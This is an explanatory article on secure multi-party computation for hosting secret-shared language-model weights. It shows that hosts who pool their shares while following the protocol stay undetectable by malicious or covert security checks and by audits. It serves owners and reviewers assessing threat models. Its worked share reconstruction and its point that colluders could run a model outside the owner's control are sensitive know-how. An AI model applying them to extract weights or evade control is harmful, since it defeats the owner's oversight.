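# Why covert and malicious security in secure computation cannot detect hosts pooling their shares of model weights

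## Secret-shared model weights and what it means to pool the shares

Secure multi-party computation (MPC) is a branch of cryptography that lets several parties compute a joint result without revealing their private inputs to one another. Its founding papers date from the 1980s. Over the past decade researchers have adapted it to neural networks, and since about 2022 to transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models.

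MPC can protect a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. An owner who does not want any single data centre to hold the weights can split them into pieces called shares and give one to each of several hosts, which then answer users' queries jointly. No host sees the weights, because one share on its own looks like random noise. The smallest number of shares that can reconstruct the weights is called the threshold, k, so the weights stay secret only if fewer than k hosts pool their shares.

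Cryptographers classify MPC protocols by the host behaviour their security proofs allow for. A semi-honest host follows the protocol but analyses everything it sees. A covert host cheats if it expects to get away with it, and a covertly secure protocol guarantees that cheating is detected with at least a stated probability. A malicious host may depart from the protocol in any way. Each class has a formal definition that compares a real run of the protocol with an imaginary one in which a trusted party does the computing, but most readers see only the label "semi-honest", "covertly secure" or "maliciously secure".

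### How an owner splits a weight

Weights are decimals and secret sharing works on whole numbers, so the owner converts them first. *Pencil* (Liu, Liu et al., 2024), a system for private training, multiplies each decimal by 2^f and rounds down, where f is the number of binary digits kept after the point. With f = 12, a weight of 0.75 becomes 0.75 × 4,096 = 3,072. All further arithmetic is modulo 2^ℓ, so a result that reaches 2^ℓ wraps round to zero.

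Additive sharing, the simplest scheme, replaces a weight w by n numbers that add up to it:

w = s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ (mod 2^ℓ)

The owner picks all the shares but one at random and sets the last so that they add up to the encoded weight. For example, if ℓ = 16, numbers wrap at 65,536. If there are three hosts, the encoded weight is 3,072, and the random shares are 51,200 and 40,000, the third share has to be 42,944, because the three add up to 134,144, which is 3,072 after wrapping twice. The two hosts with the random shares can add them to get 25,664, but they learn nothing about the weight, because the third share could be any number and so any value of the weight is still possible. Additive sharing needs every share to recover the weight, so k equals n.

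Shamir sharing, which Adi Shamir published in 1979, lets the owner choose a smaller k. The owner hides the weight as the constant term of a polynomial with otherwise random coefficients, working modulo a prime p:

P(x) = w + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₖ₋₁xᵏ⁻¹ (mod p)

Host number i receives the value P(i). A polynomial of degree k − 1 has exactly one course through k points, so any set A of k hosts can work back to the constant term:

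w = Σ P(i) · Π j / (j − i) (mod p)

The sum runs over the hosts i in A, and the product over the other hosts j in A. For k = 2, the polynomial is a straight line. With w = 3,072, a₁ = 20,000 and p = 65,537, the three hosts get 23,072, 43,072 and 63,072. Hosts 1 and 3 recover the weight as (3 × 23,072 − 63,072) / 2 = 3,072. A single host cannot determine the weight because it has only one point, and a line through one point can cross the vertical axis anywhere.

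Papers define t differently. In *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (2025), t is the degree of the polynomial, and t + 1 shares recover the secret. In *Secret Sharing with Snitching* (Dziembowski, Faust and colleagues, 2024), t is the number of shares needed to recover it. With t = 2, recovering the secret therefore takes three colluding hosts under the first definition and two under the second.

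Systems with three hosts often use a variant of additive sharing called replicated sharing. The owner splits the weight into three additive pieces and gives each host a different two, so any two hosts together hold all three. The duplication speeds up multiplication and lowers k from three to two. *Mosformer* (Cheng, Xia and colleagues, 2025) lists two well-known systems of this kind, PUMA and Ditto.

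### One query through the hosts

Suppose a user sends a question to a model whose owner has split the weights into shares held by several hosts. The user's software turns the text into numbers, splits each number into shares the same way, and sends each host one share of every number. Each host then has a share of the question and a share of the model, which it keeps from query to query.

Hosts can add two secret-shared numbers without exchanging messages. Each host adds its share of one number to its share of the other, and the results are shares of the sum. Multiplying a shared number by a number that every host knows works the same way. Multiplying a secret weight w by a secret input x is harder, because the product of two sums contains cross terms, such as host 1's share of w times host 2's share of x, and host 1 must not see host 2's share.

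The usual remedy is a Beaver triple, which *SecureRouter* (2026) describes for two parties. Before the query arrives, the hosts receive shares of two random numbers a and b and of their product c = ab. Each host subtracts its share of a from its share of w, does likewise with b and x, and sends the two results to the others. All hosts thereby learn the differences ε = w − a and δ = x − b. These give nothing away, since a and b are random and serve only once. The product then follows from multiplying out (a + ε)(b + δ):

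wx = c + εb + δa + εδ

Every term on the right is either public or a shared number multiplied by a public one, so each host can compute its own share of wx alone (one host adds the public term εδ). The hosts only have to send each other the masked differences, not their shares of the weights themselves. After each multiplication, they have to trim the result, because multiplying two numbers with f digits after the point gives one with 2f.

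Many designs have an extra party, the dealer, produce the triples. A dealer who tells one host the value of a also reveals the weight to that host, since w = ε + a and ε is public. An owner who relies on a dealer therefore has to worry about the dealer as well as the hosts.

A transformer also contains steps that are not sums and products: Softmax, which turns scores into proportions, the activation functions between layers, and the normalisation that keeps values in range. Hosts approximate these with polynomials, look them up in tables, or break them down into comparisons of which of two numbers is larger. A processor does such a comparison in one instruction. Mosformer needs 18 rounds of messages and 24ℓ − 8 bits per comparison, or 760 bits at ℓ = 32, which Cheng and colleagues present as a large improvement. In *Secure Outlier-Aware Large Language Model Inference*, Zhao and Fang (2026)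 timed CrypTen, an MPC library from 2021, running the 7-billion-parameter model Llama2-7B on a 512-token prompt (a token is a word or part of one). Softmax, activation and normalisation took 315 of the 429 seconds.

After the last layer, the hosts hold shares of the output. They send these to the user, whose software combines them to recover the answer. For a longer text, the hosts repeat the process token by token, and no one reconstructs a weight at any stage.

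### What it costs today

Llama2-7B processes a 64-token input in less than a second without cryptography, but takes 170 seconds under CrypTen, by Zhao and Fang's measurements. Work in 2025 and 2026 has narrowed the gap. Zhao and Fang's own system, SOAL, limits the rare extreme values inside the network so that it can use approximations that need less computation. *MPCACHE* (Zeng, Dong and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) showed how to drop most of the model's stored record of earlier tokens without a large loss of quality. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) replaced hand-built protocols for the non-linear steps with a compiler. All of these assume semi-honest parties. Mosformer is maliciously secure, and so is the framework for larger groups of hosts presented in *SMASH* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, August 2026).

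| System | Model | Who computes | Time | Traffic | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOAL (Zhao and Fang) | Llama2-7B, 512-token prompt | User, model provider, dealer | 194 s for one token | 261 GB | Semi-honest |
| SOAL (Zhao and Fang) | Mixtral 8x7B, 512-token prompt | User, model provider, dealer | 668 s for one token | 985 GB | Semi-honest |
| MPCache (Zeng and colleagues) | 7-billion-parameter class | Three parties | 36–58 s, against 76 s with the full record | 3.4–8.4 times less than with the full record | Semi-honest |
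| FuseFSS (Ma and colleagues) | BERT and GPT-style models | Two servers, dealer | 1.24–1.5 times faster than SIGMA, an earlier system | 9–16% less than SIGMA | Semi-honest |
| Mosformer (Cheng and colleagues) | A basic transformer block, not a full language model | Three servers | 3.4–5.3 times faster than earlier malicious designs | 1.8–4.3 times less | Malicious |
| SMASH (Lv and colleagues) | Language models | Several hosts | Up to 18.9 times faster than earlier frameworks | Grows in proportion to the number of hosts | Malicious |

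The rows are not directly comparable, since the teams used different hardware, networks and baselines. Zhao and Fang ran two A100 graphics processors with a 10 GB/s link between them, which is far better than most connections between separate companies. Some systems also move part of the work to a preparatory phase. When Zhao and Fang applied their method to SIGMA, in which a dealer hands out keys in advance, GPT-2 needed 7.6 seconds and 4.6 GB for a 512-token prompt, but also 62 GB of fresh key material.

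The models are still small. BERT and GPT-2 date from 2018 and 2019, and even Mixtral is an open model from 2023. But malicious security is no longer always slower than semi-honest security. Cheng and colleagues also ran Mosformer on full models such as BERT and GPT-2, and report that its online phase, which runs once the query has arrived, is 1.2 to 9 times faster than several semi-honest systems. An owner choosing among hosting offers may therefore see ones labelled maliciously secure fairly often.

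As the column on who computes shows, several of these systems do not give the weights to outside hosts. In SOAL, the model provider is one of the two computing parties and already knows the weights. Ma and colleagues treat the weights as public unless stated otherwise and protect the user's prompt. If the two servers in FuseFSS colluded, they would learn the prompt, but there might be no secret weights for them to learn. Mosformer, where three servers hold shares of all inputs, is closer to the hosting case. So is the design by Seo, Catak and colleagues (2026) in *Federated Inference*, where several organisations split their models additively among a group of computing parties. Seo and colleagues give latencies only for small models.

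### Passive share pooling

In passive share pooling, hosts combine copies of their shares outside the protocol while sending every protocol message as prescribed. In the Shamir example above, host 3 sends host 1 the number 63,072 over any private channel. Host 1 combines it with its own share in one line of arithmetic to get 3,072, then divides by 4,096 to recover the weight, 0.75. It does the same for every other weight in the file. Both hosts continue to answer queries correctly.

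Pooling the shares requires less data transfer than running the service. Cheng and colleagues note that MPC systems for transformers typically use 64-bit arithmetic, so one additive share of a 7-billion-parameter model is about 56 GB. SOAL moves more than four times as much data to produce a single token. Hosts can pool their stored shares at any time, not just during a query, and a host that kept a copy after the contract ended could still pool it.

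Dziembowski and colleagues write that "security completely collapses" once enough shareholders send each other their shares. The dealer, who split the secret, cannot detect this without access to the channel the shareholders used. They also describe a subtler form, in which the colluders feed their shares into a second MPC protocol and extract what they want from the secret without any of them seeing another's share. In this way, hosts could run a secret-shared model for their own purposes, outside the owner's control, without ever assembling the weights in one place.

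Pooling is easy to confuse with other things that can go wrong at a host, and the remedies differ.

Maliciously secure protocols check for wrong messages, which a host may send, for example, to corrupt an answer or to provoke a reaction that leaks information. In *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026), each shared value carries a tag, a kind of checksum that a cheating host cannot recompute. When testers altered a share or its tag, the run aborted within 0.10 to 0.65 milliseconds on a local network. The check detected the change because the value that arrived differed from the one the protocol called for. Hosts that pool their shares still send the correct values, so this check cannot detect the pooling.

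A host may also stop early. The survey *Private Transformer Inference in MLaaS* (2025) describes a participant who refuses to transmit data, in which case the inference cannot finish but the data stay private. By contrast, hosts that pool their shares can reconstruct the weights while the service keeps running normally.

Pooling is hardest to distinguish from a break-in where an outsider copies the shares of k hosts, since the result for the weights is the same. But in a break-in the hosts are victims, and better security, separate software and separate administrators at each site make the attack harder. These measures don't restrain hosts who have decided to cooperate. Dziembowski and colleagues make a similar distinction. Their scheme aims to make colluders fear betrayal by one another, and they exclude a single adversary who controls enough shareholders, since that adversary already knows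 the secret and needs no accomplice.

### The non-collusion assumption

In most systems, the owner's protection against pooling is the assumption that fewer than k hosts will pool their shares, which the security proof takes as given. Liu and colleagues call this assumption critical to the MPC systems for private training that they reviewed, and observe that two colluding servers are enough to break the protocol in most of them. Seo and colleagues state a version of it explicitly, assuming that collusion is too limited for any single entity to see all the sensitive assets.

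The case for assuming that hosts will not collude depends largely on who they are, because the weights of a valuable model are a strong temptation. In *Silent Guardians*, Li and Zhang (2026) present a two-server protocol for decision trees. They propose independent cloud providers such as Amazon's AWS and Microsoft's Azure as the hosts, and consider collusion between them unlikely in practice. That is plausible for large firms with reputations and competing interests. Dziembowski and colleagues note that the assumption requires honest parties to leak nothing even when they could leak unnoticed and profit from it. They think that is unrealistic for anonymous participants with no reputation to lose.

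An owner can rely less on the assumption by raising k. With additive sharing among n hosts, one host that refuses to pool its share protects the weights, although Liu and colleagues point out that such all-or-nothing designs slow down considerably as the number of parties grows. An owner can also keep one of the additive shares and take part in every computation. The other hosts could then pool everything they have and still lack one share, but the owner would have to stay online and do part of the work, which is much of what outsourcing was meant to avoid.

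Most published work does not promise more than this. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Models to Services*, a survey of security research on hosted language models, describe cryptographic work as assuming a curious provider, one that looks but does not tamper. Security against malicious servers is a stronger guarantee, but it does not necessarily cover collusion. Li and Zhang's abstract can give the impression that it does, because it states that malicious servers cannot learn anything about the client's input or the model. Later in the paper, however, they specify that their check on the result is secure against a single malicious server, and they leave resistance to collusion for future work. Mosformer's guarantee likewise holds for three non-colluding servers of which one is corrupt. A reviewer who finds the words "maliciously secure" in a proposal to host model weights therefore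 has to establish whether that guarantee covers pooling.

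## What the security definition promises, and for how many hosts

"Maliciously secure" is shorthand for a theorem that compares two runs of the same computation. In the real run, an attacker controls some of the hosts while the others follow the protocol. In the hypothetical ideal run, all parties give their data to a trusted party that computes and returns the results. The protocol is secure if an attacker can achieve nothing more in the real run than in the ideal one. Whether pooling violates this guarantee depends on what the attacker holds in the ideal run and on how many hosts it can control under the theorem.

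### The ideal run and the real run

*How To Simulate It* (Lindell, 2017) uses encryption to explain why the definition compares two runs instead of simply requiring that nobody learns anything. An eavesdropper may know something about a message before intercepting it, such as that it is in English, so no cipher can guarantee that an eavesdropper knows nothing about it. Cryptographers instead compare an eavesdropper who receives the encrypted message with one who receives nothing. If the second can work out as much as the first, the encrypted message revealed nothing.

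In a joint computation the parties are supposed to learn something, namely the result, so the harmless alternative has to include it. Aumann and Lindell (2010), in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, describe the ideal run in five steps:

1. Each party has an input. The attacker also has an auxiliary input, which stands for whatever it knew beforehand.
2. The honest parties send their inputs to the trusted party. The attacker sees the inputs of the corrupted parties and decides what they send: the true input, a different one of the same length, or a message that aborts the run.
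3. The trusted party computes the function and sends the attacker the corrupted parties' results.
4. The attacker tells the trusted party either to continue, in which case the honest parties get their results too, or to stop, in which case they learn only which party stopped the run.
5. The honest parties output what they received. The attacker outputs anything it can feasibly compute from the corrupted parties' inputs, its auxiliary input and the results it received.

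The ideal run allows false inputs and early stops because a protocol cannot in general prevent a party from lying about its own data or switching off its machine. The fifth step matters most for pooling because it lets the attacker combine the inputs of all the parties it controls in any way.

The real run has no trusted party. The honest parties follow the protocol, and the attacker sends all messages on behalf of the corrupted ones, using any strategy a computer could carry out in a reasonable time. At the end, each honest party produces an output and so does the attacker, as in the ideal run.

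The comparison includes honest parties' outputs because users want correct answers as well as secrecy. If corrupted hosts could make a user receive a wrong answer, the user's output would differ between the two runs, and the protocol would fail the test even if it leaked nothing.

### The formal statement

Aumann and Lindell's definition of malicious security requires that for every attacker A there is a simulator S such that, for every set I of corrupted parties,

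IDEAL(f, S(z), I; x, n) ≡ REAL(π, A(z), I; x, n)

| Symbol | Meaning | With hosted weights |
|---|---|---|
| f | The function to compute, with a result for each party | The model's answer, which goes to the user |
| π | The protocol | The hosts' rules for exchanging messages |
| I | The set of corrupted parties, fixed before the run | For example, hosts 1 and 2 |
| A | The attacker in the real run | Whoever controls hosts 1 and 2 |
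| S | The simulator, which plays the attacker in the ideal run | An algorithm that the author of the proof has to supply |
| x | The list of all parties' inputs | The user's question and, in some theorems, the hosts' shares |
| z | The auxiliary input | For example, a share that someone copied last year |
| n | The security parameter, such as a key length | A setting that makes the cryptography harder to break |
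| IDEAL, REAL | The honest parties' outputs together with the attacker's | The user's answer and whatever the attacker worked out |

In this formula n is not the number of hosts, for which Aumann and Lindell write m.

The sign ≡ means that the two outcomes are computationally indistinguishable. Imagine a test D, which can be any efficient program that reads an outcome and prints 1 or 0. The outcomes are indistinguishable if, for every such test,

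|Pr[D(IDEAL) = 1] − Pr[D(REAL) = 1]| ≤ μ(n)

where μ is negligible, meaning that as n grows it eventually falls below 1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ and every other fraction of this kind. In other words, no feasible test can tell, except with a tiny advantage over guessing, whether it is looking at the real run or the ideal one.

S is called a "simulator" because it usually runs the real attacker A as a subroutine and feeds it fake protocol messages. If A cannot tell them from real ones, it behaves as it would in a real run, and S outputs whatever A outputs. Lindell lists three tasks for S when the attacker is malicious. S must produce a convincing view for the attacker, work out which inputs the attacker is effectively using so it can send them to the trusted party, and make the view fit the result that comes back. Semi-honest attackers are easier to handle because they use their true inputs, so S only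 has to produce the corrupted parties' views from their inputs and results.

Aumann and Lindell also define successful cheating as doing something that is impossible in the ideal model, such as learning more about the honest parties' inputs than the result reveals. An attacker that replaces the random numbers the protocol calls for with pseudorandom ones, which a computer generates from a short seed, breaks the protocol's rules but does not cheat. Hosts that hold secret-shared weights can do the owner serious harm without cheating in this sense.

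### One share and two shares, modulo 101

Suppose an owner splits a single weight, 42, among three hosts so that any two of them can recover it. Working modulo 101, the owner draws a random slope, 17, and gives host number i the value 42 + 17i. The shares are 59, 76 and 93.

Suppose the attacker controls only host 1, whose share is 59. If the weight were 0, a slope of 59 would produce that share. If the weight were 100, a slope of 60 would produce it, because 100 + 60 = 160, which is 59 modulo 101. Each of the 101 possible weights fits with exactly one slope, and the owner was equally likely to draw any of them, so the share is no evidence for one weight over another. Host 1's share is also equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100, whatever the weight is. A simulator that does not know the weight can therefore give the attacker a random number from 0 to 100 instead of the share, and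 the attacker cannot distinguish the two, even with unlimited computing power.

The simulator must also fake the messages that host 1 receives. In a multiplication, those are the other hosts' shares of the masked weight, w − a. Suppose a is 30 and is shared with slope 5, so the hosts hold 35, 40 and 45. Each host subtracts its share of a from its share of the weight, which gives 24, 36 and 48. Host 1 receives the 36 and the 48 and works out that w − a is 12, which matches 42 − 30.

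The simulator is not given 42 or 30. It has given host 1 two random numbers as its shares, say 8 for the weight and 70 for a, so host 1's share of the difference is 8 − 70, or 39 modulo 101. The simulator picks a random difference, say 90. The line that starts at 90 and passes through 39 at host 1 has a slope of 50, so its values are 89 at host 2 and 38 at host 3. The simulator sends host 1 those two numbers as the messages. In a real run, host 1's two shares and the difference are also independent random numbers, and together they determine the two messages. The fake view therefore has exactly the same distribution as the real one.

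If the attacker receives an answer, for instance because a corrupted host is also a user, the simulator gets that answer from the trusted party and must choose the last messages to match it. The definition doesn't limit what the answers reveal. If the whole model were a single weight, 42, and a user could ask for its product with 1, the answer would reveal the weight, and the protocol would still be secure. Escudero (2022), in *An Introduction to Secret-Sharing-Based Secure Multiparty Computation*, makes the same point about functions whose output reveals an input. An owner who wants to stop users from reconstructing a model from its answers needs some other protection.

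If the attacker controls hosts 1 and 2, it can recover the weight by computing 2 × 59 − 76 = 42. A simulator without the weight would have to invent two shares, r and s, and the attacker can test whether 2r − s equals 42. Real shares always pass, while two random numbers pass with probability 1/101, so the test distinguishes the real run from the simulated one with an advantage of about 0.99. No other way of choosing r and s works for every weight, because 2r − s can take 101 values and at least one of them must come up with probability at most 1/101. If the weight has that value, the advantage is at least as large. Real systems use much larger moduli, which bring the advantage closer to 1.

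The simulation can succeed only if the simulator starts with the weight or the two shares. Whether it does depends on how the ideal run is set up in the theorem.

### One attacker for all the corrupted hosts

The formula has a single attacker, A, for the whole set I, however many hosts the set contains. Escudero suggests picturing A as a coordinator who directs the corrupted parties, or picturing those parties as several identities of one entity. Cryptographers use this convention because parties working together may learn things that none of them could learn alone, and a protocol that ignored this would offer little protection. They therefore assume the worst case, in which all corrupted parties combine everything they see into one joint view.

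*Securing Multiparty Protocols against the Exposure of Data to Honest Parties*, by Laud and Pankova, describes the single "monolithic adversary" as part of universal composability, a common framework for proving that protocols stay secure when they run alongside others. The paper defines a passively corrupted party as one that follows the protocol as an honest party would but shares all its internal state with the attacker. Hosts that follow the protocol while pooling their shares fit this definition, and the attacker corresponds to the place where they collect the copies.

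The theorem thus already assumes that the corrupted hosts, up to the bound t, have pooled their shares, and it guarantees that they gain nothing by doing so. In the example above, t is 1, so a single corrupted host has no other share to pool with its own. Suppose the owner adds a term to the polynomial and computes 42 + 17i + 5i², so that recovery takes three hosts. The first three shares are then 64, 96 and 37. Hosts 1 and 2 learn nothing about the weight by pooling 64 and 96. A weight of 0, for instance, fits both shares if the coefficients are 80 and 85 instead of 17 and 5, and every other weight fits with its own pair of coefficients. Once host 3 contributes its 37, the three hosts can compute 3 × 64 − 3 × 96 + 37, which is 42 modulo 101.

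This does protect against pooling. A service with k = 3 and a proof for t = 2 is safe against any two of its hosts, even if they belong to the same company or agreed to cooperate from the start.

However, the convention doesn't match what many owners believe about their hosts. An owner might expect all three data centres to be curious, but none of them to share what it sees. In the standard model, three curious hosts count as one attacker with three shares, so the owner has to describe at least some of the hosts as entirely honest. Laud and Pankova encountered a version of this problem when they studied attacks that make one honest party learn another's data. Earlier frameworks give each party its own attacker, but they use the joint view of all the attackers in the final comparison. If every party has an attacker, that comparison includes all the shares, and no protocol built on threshold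 secret sharing can pass.

Laud and Pankova divide the parties into coalitions, limit the size of each coalition instead of the total number of corrupted parties, and include only one coalition's view in the comparison. Such a theorem could cover a service in which every host is curious, as long as no coalition reaches k. It would describe the owner's situation better than the standard model does, but it would still assume that the coalitions do not work together. One earlier framework is called "collusion-preserving", a name a reviewer could easily misread. Laud and Pankova describe it as ensuring that parties cannot use the protocol to exchange more information than they could without it. It does not stop hosts from exchanging everything over a private channel of their own.

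### When the shares are the hosts' own inputs

The definition leaves the inputs to be specified in each theorem. One option is to treat each share as the private input of the host that stores it. The function f then takes the three shares and the user's question, reconstructs the weight inside the trusted party, and returns the answer to the user.

Suppose the attacker controls hosts 1 and 2. In the ideal run, it has their inputs, 59 and 76, from the start. In the fifth step, it can output anything it can compute from them, including 2 × 59 − 76 = 42. The real and ideal attackers both output 42, so the two runs match and, by Aumann and Lindell's criterion, no one has cheated. Shares copied outside the run don't change this result. If host 1 sold its share last year to whoever now controls host 2, the 59 is part of the auxiliary input z, which both attackers receive.

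In this case the theorem still protects the honest parties' inputs, which include the user's question and host 3's share. Protecting the question may be quite valuable. The protocol will not reveal to hosts 1 and 2 that host 3 holds 93, but they can calculate it from their own shares, since 2 × 76 − 59 = 93. This does not count as cheating, because the ideal attacker can do the same calculation.

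The underlying problem is that the owner takes no part in the run. No party has the weights as its input, so guaranteeing each party's privacy does not protect them. Lindell's treatment of two-party protocols leaves out the case in which both parties are corrupt, on the ground that "there is nothing to protect". That is true for the two parties, but this case matters most to an owner who has split a model between two hosts.

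A theorem of this type can therefore have a corruption bound larger than k − 1 and still be correct. For example, an operator might use a protocol proven secure against any two corrupt hosts out of three, and store the weights in the 2-of-3 form above so that the service survives the loss of a machine. The proposal's claim that the protocol is maliciously secure even if all hosts but one are corrupt would be true, but any two hosts could still recover every weight. Covert security would not change this, because it gives the ideal attacker an extra instruction for cheating, which an attacker who already holds k shares does not need.

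The definition also lets corrupted parties alter the answers, because they may change their inputs in the ideal run. For example, host 1 may submit 60 instead of its true share. If f reconstructs the weight from the first two shares, it gets 2 × 60 − 76 = 44, and the user receives an answer from a slightly different model. The theorem still holds when this happens. A check in f can prevent the substitution. The numbers 60, 76 and 93 do not lie on a line, so a trusted party that looks at all three shares can reject them. Malicious security does not imply such a check, so a reviewer who cares about the model's integrity should look for one in the definition of f.

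### When a trusted party holds the weights for the owner

The other option is to include the owner. In the first stage, the owner gives the weights to the trusted party, which then keeps them while it answers one question after another. Cryptographers call a computation with several stages and a memory "reactive". The hosts have no inputs of their own. The shares exist only in the real run, where the protocol uses them to do what the trusted party does in the ideal run.

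This model is better for an owner because it treats the weights as a secret that the hosts are not supposed to have. If one host is corrupted, the simulator gives the attacker a random number as the share, as in the example. If hosts 1 and 2 are both corrupted, the real attacker outputs 42, but the ideal attacker has nothing to compute it from except any answers it receives, so the simulation fails. Pooling by k hosts is a breach in this model, so nobody can prove the theorem for k corrupted hosts. The theorem can cover only sets I with at most t members, where t is at most k − 1.

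The restriction is often just a phrase, such as "for every I of size at most t", "assuming an honest majority" or "with one corrupt server". For an owner worried about pooling, it is the most important phrase in the theorem. Mosformer's bound of one corrupt server is the highest that replicated sharing permits, because k is two.

The theorem gives no guarantee when more than t hosts are corrupted. A protocol might in principle stay secure then, but threshold sharing does not, as the sum 2 × 59 − 76 shows. *On Achieving the "Best of Both Worlds" in Secure Multiparty Computation* (Ishai, Katz and colleagues, 2010) calls protocols that rely on an honest majority "completely insecure" once that assumption fails.

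How high t can go depends on the type of protocol. Escudero sorts the main designs by the share of hosts that an attacker may control, writing n for the number of parties:

| Attacker | Strength of the guarantee | Bound | Largest t with five hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the protocol | Perfect: no chance of failure, even against unlimited computing power | t < n/2 | 2 |
| Deviates | Perfect | t < n/3 | 1 |
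| Deviates | Statistical: a tiny chance of failure | t < n/2 | 2 |
| Deviates | Dishonest-majority designs | t < n | 4 |

The bound of n/2 comes from multiplication. If each host multiplies its share of one number by its share of another, the results lie on a polynomial of twice the degree, 2(k − 1), and determining that polynomial takes 2k − 1 hosts. Five hosts that multiply this way can therefore use a threshold of at most three.

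Protocols of this family normally set k to t + 1. An owner with five hosts who moves from the design in the first row to the one in the second gains protection against hosts that send wrong messages, but k drops from three to two. Fewer hosts then need to pool their shares to take the weights, even though the service has a stronger security label.

Dishonest-majority designs allow t to be as high as n − 1, which matches additive sharing, where k is n. But Ishai and colleagues point out that such protocols cannot guarantee that the honest parties get a result if even one party misbehaves. In a commercial service, any one of the hosts can therefore take the model offline.

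Some theorems include a second guarantee that applies if too many parties are corrupt. *Best of Both Worlds*, a paper on fall-back security, shows how to build protocols that keep their full guarantee against the groups of attackers they were designed for and add a weaker one, based on computational assumptions, against any number of corruptions. A reviewer should check whose secrets the weaker guarantee covers. It can protect an input that an honest party still keeps to itself, such as a user's question, but not weights that the owner has already shared with threshold k, because any k shares determine the weights no matter which protocol the hosts run.

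If the owner instead keeps a share and computes alongside the hosts, the weights are an honest party's input, and a theorem for t = n − 1 covers the case where all the outside hosts are corrupt and pool what they have. So "secure against all but one corrupted party" can mean that the weights are safe from all the hosts together, or that any two hosts can recover them. To find out which, a reviewer has to check who the parties are, who supplies the weights to f, and how many shares it takes to recover them.

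## Whether pooling changes anything an honest host can see

Hosts that pool copies of their shares and otherwise follow the protocol send exactly the messages that honest hosts would have sent. An owner whose protocol is secure only up to t corrupted hosts therefore cannot rely on the other hosts to notice if more than t pool their shares.

### Two runs with the same messages

In the earlier multiplication modulo 101, host 1 masks its share of the weight, 59, and sends 24, while host 2 masks its share, 76, and sends 36. If host 2 had emailed its share to host 1 beforehand, host 1 could have worked out that the weight is 42. But host 1 would still have to send 24 and host 2 would still send 36, so host 3 would receive the same two numbers either way.

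The general proof works the same way. Write s for the list of all the hosts' shares, x for the user's question, and r for all the random values that anyone uses in the run. Host 3's view, V₃, consists of its inputs, its own random values and the messages it receives. Since the protocol fixes how every party computes every message, the view is a fixed function of s, x and r:

V₃ = F(s, x, r)

If hosts 1 and 2 pool their shares but send every message as prescribed, they compute each one by the same rules from the same values. F stays the same, and so does the way the owner, the user and the hosts choose s, x and r. V₃ therefore has the same distribution in both runs. Let T be any test that reads the view and prints 1 to raise an alarm. Then

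Pr[T(V₃) = 1 | hosts 1 and 2 pool] = Pr[T(V₃) = 1 | all hosts honest]

The two sides are exactly equal, so the proof needs no simulator, no assumption that some cipher is hard to break, and no limit on the computing power of T. It holds for any number of pooling hosts. It also covers honest hosts that compare their views to look for pooling, because their joint view is also a fixed function of s, x and r.

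### Detection accuracy

The equation does not determine how high the alarm rate is. A protocol could instruct host 3 to accuse host 1 in a random half of all runs, and host 3 would then "catch" a pooling host half the time but accuse an innocent one just as often. Covert security rules this out with a condition called detection accuracy. As Aumann and Lindell define it, the probability that one honest party reports another honest party as a cheater must be negligible. They consider this crucial because otherwise a party caught cheating could blame an anomaly in the protocol.

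When all hosts are honest, detection accuracy means that host 3 accuses hosts 1 and 2 with only negligible probability. Host 3's view has the same distribution when hosts 1 and 2 pool their shares, so host 3 accuses them with the same probability. If that probability is 2⁻⁴⁰ per query and the service answers a million queries a day, host 3 would accuse them about once in 3,000 years, whether or not they pool.

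Aumann and Lindell write that honest parties cannot detect cheating when the corrupted parties behave honestly, because detecting it would contradict detection accuracy. They use this to prove that covert security implies a form of semi-honest security.

They also conclude that a covertly secure protocol stays secure against attackers whose cheating goes undetected. That may sound reassuring to an owner whose hosts pool undetected, but it depends on what the attacker has in the ideal run. The weakest of their three definitions of covert security requires that

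Pr[all honest parties report the same corrupted party] ≥ ε · Δ − μ(n)

Here ε is the deterrence factor, Δ is a test's advantage in distinguishing the real run from the ideal one, and μ(n) is negligible. If the attacker behaves like an honest party, the left side is negligible. If ε is not negligible, Δ must then be negligible, so the attacker gained nothing it could not have gained in the ideal run.

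For pooling, this is true if the theorem treats the shares as the hosts' own inputs. The result is different if a trusted party holds the weights for the owner. In the arithmetic modulo 101, Δ is then at least 100/101 for at least one value of the weight when two hosts pool, unless the answers already reveal the weight. The inequality can then hold only if ε is negligible. No protocol in this setting can offer a useful deterrence factor against k corrupted hosts, so a theorem of covert security can cover at most k − 1 corrupted hosts.

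### An audit rule with a 1% false-alarm rate

Accepting some false alarms does not help an owner detect pooling. Suppose the owner collects the messages that host 3 receives each day, computes some statistic from them, and investigates whenever the result is among the most unusual 1% for honest hosts. Over 1,000 days, this rule produces about ten alarms, whether or not hosts 1 and 2 have pooled their shares. An owner who put the chance of pooling at 5% before an alarm should still put it at 5% afterward, since the alarm was equally likely either way.

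A trade-off function describes the best that any such rule can do. *When Are Trade-Off Functions Testable from Finite Samples?* (2026) defines it as the lowest achievable miss rate for each false-alarm rate α. When the two distributions are the same, the function is 1 − α. A rule with a 1% false-alarm rate therefore misses 99% of pooling cases, one with a 20% rate misses 80%, and one with no false alarms misses all of them.

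A longer record doesn't help, because the messages from 100 days, taken together, also have the same distribution whether or not the hosts pool. If each day independently has a 1% chance of looking unusual, an owner who investigates when at least one day in 100 looks unusual will do so with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, in both cases. A better statistic doesn't help either, and even a classifier trained on a million logs from honest hosts and a million from pooling hosts would have no difference to learn.

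Repeated observation does expose many other kinds of cheating. Aumann and Lindell give the example of a coin-tossing protocol in which a cheat makes 1 come up twice as often as 0. A single 1 is not enough evidence, since honest parties get it half the time. But every toss is biased, so the evidence accumulates. In 1,000 tosses, honest parties get about 500 ones, typically give or take 16, while the cheat gets about 667.

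*Effective Secrecy* (2013) reaches a similar result for an observer trying to detect a hidden transmission. If the signal meets a certain condition, the observer's false-alarm and miss rates add up to nearly 1 even over a long observation, which is barely better than guessing. The sender has to design the signal to meet that condition, whereas pooling hosts only have to keep following the protocol.

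### Auditors who read every message, and services with no honest host

An outside auditor who records every message between the hosts sees more than host 3 does, but that record is also a fixed function of s, x and r. The auditor's alarm rate is therefore also the same whether or not hosts pool their shares. Even if the auditor demands each host's share and random values and recomputes every message, the results match the record, because the pooling hosts used the values the protocol called for.

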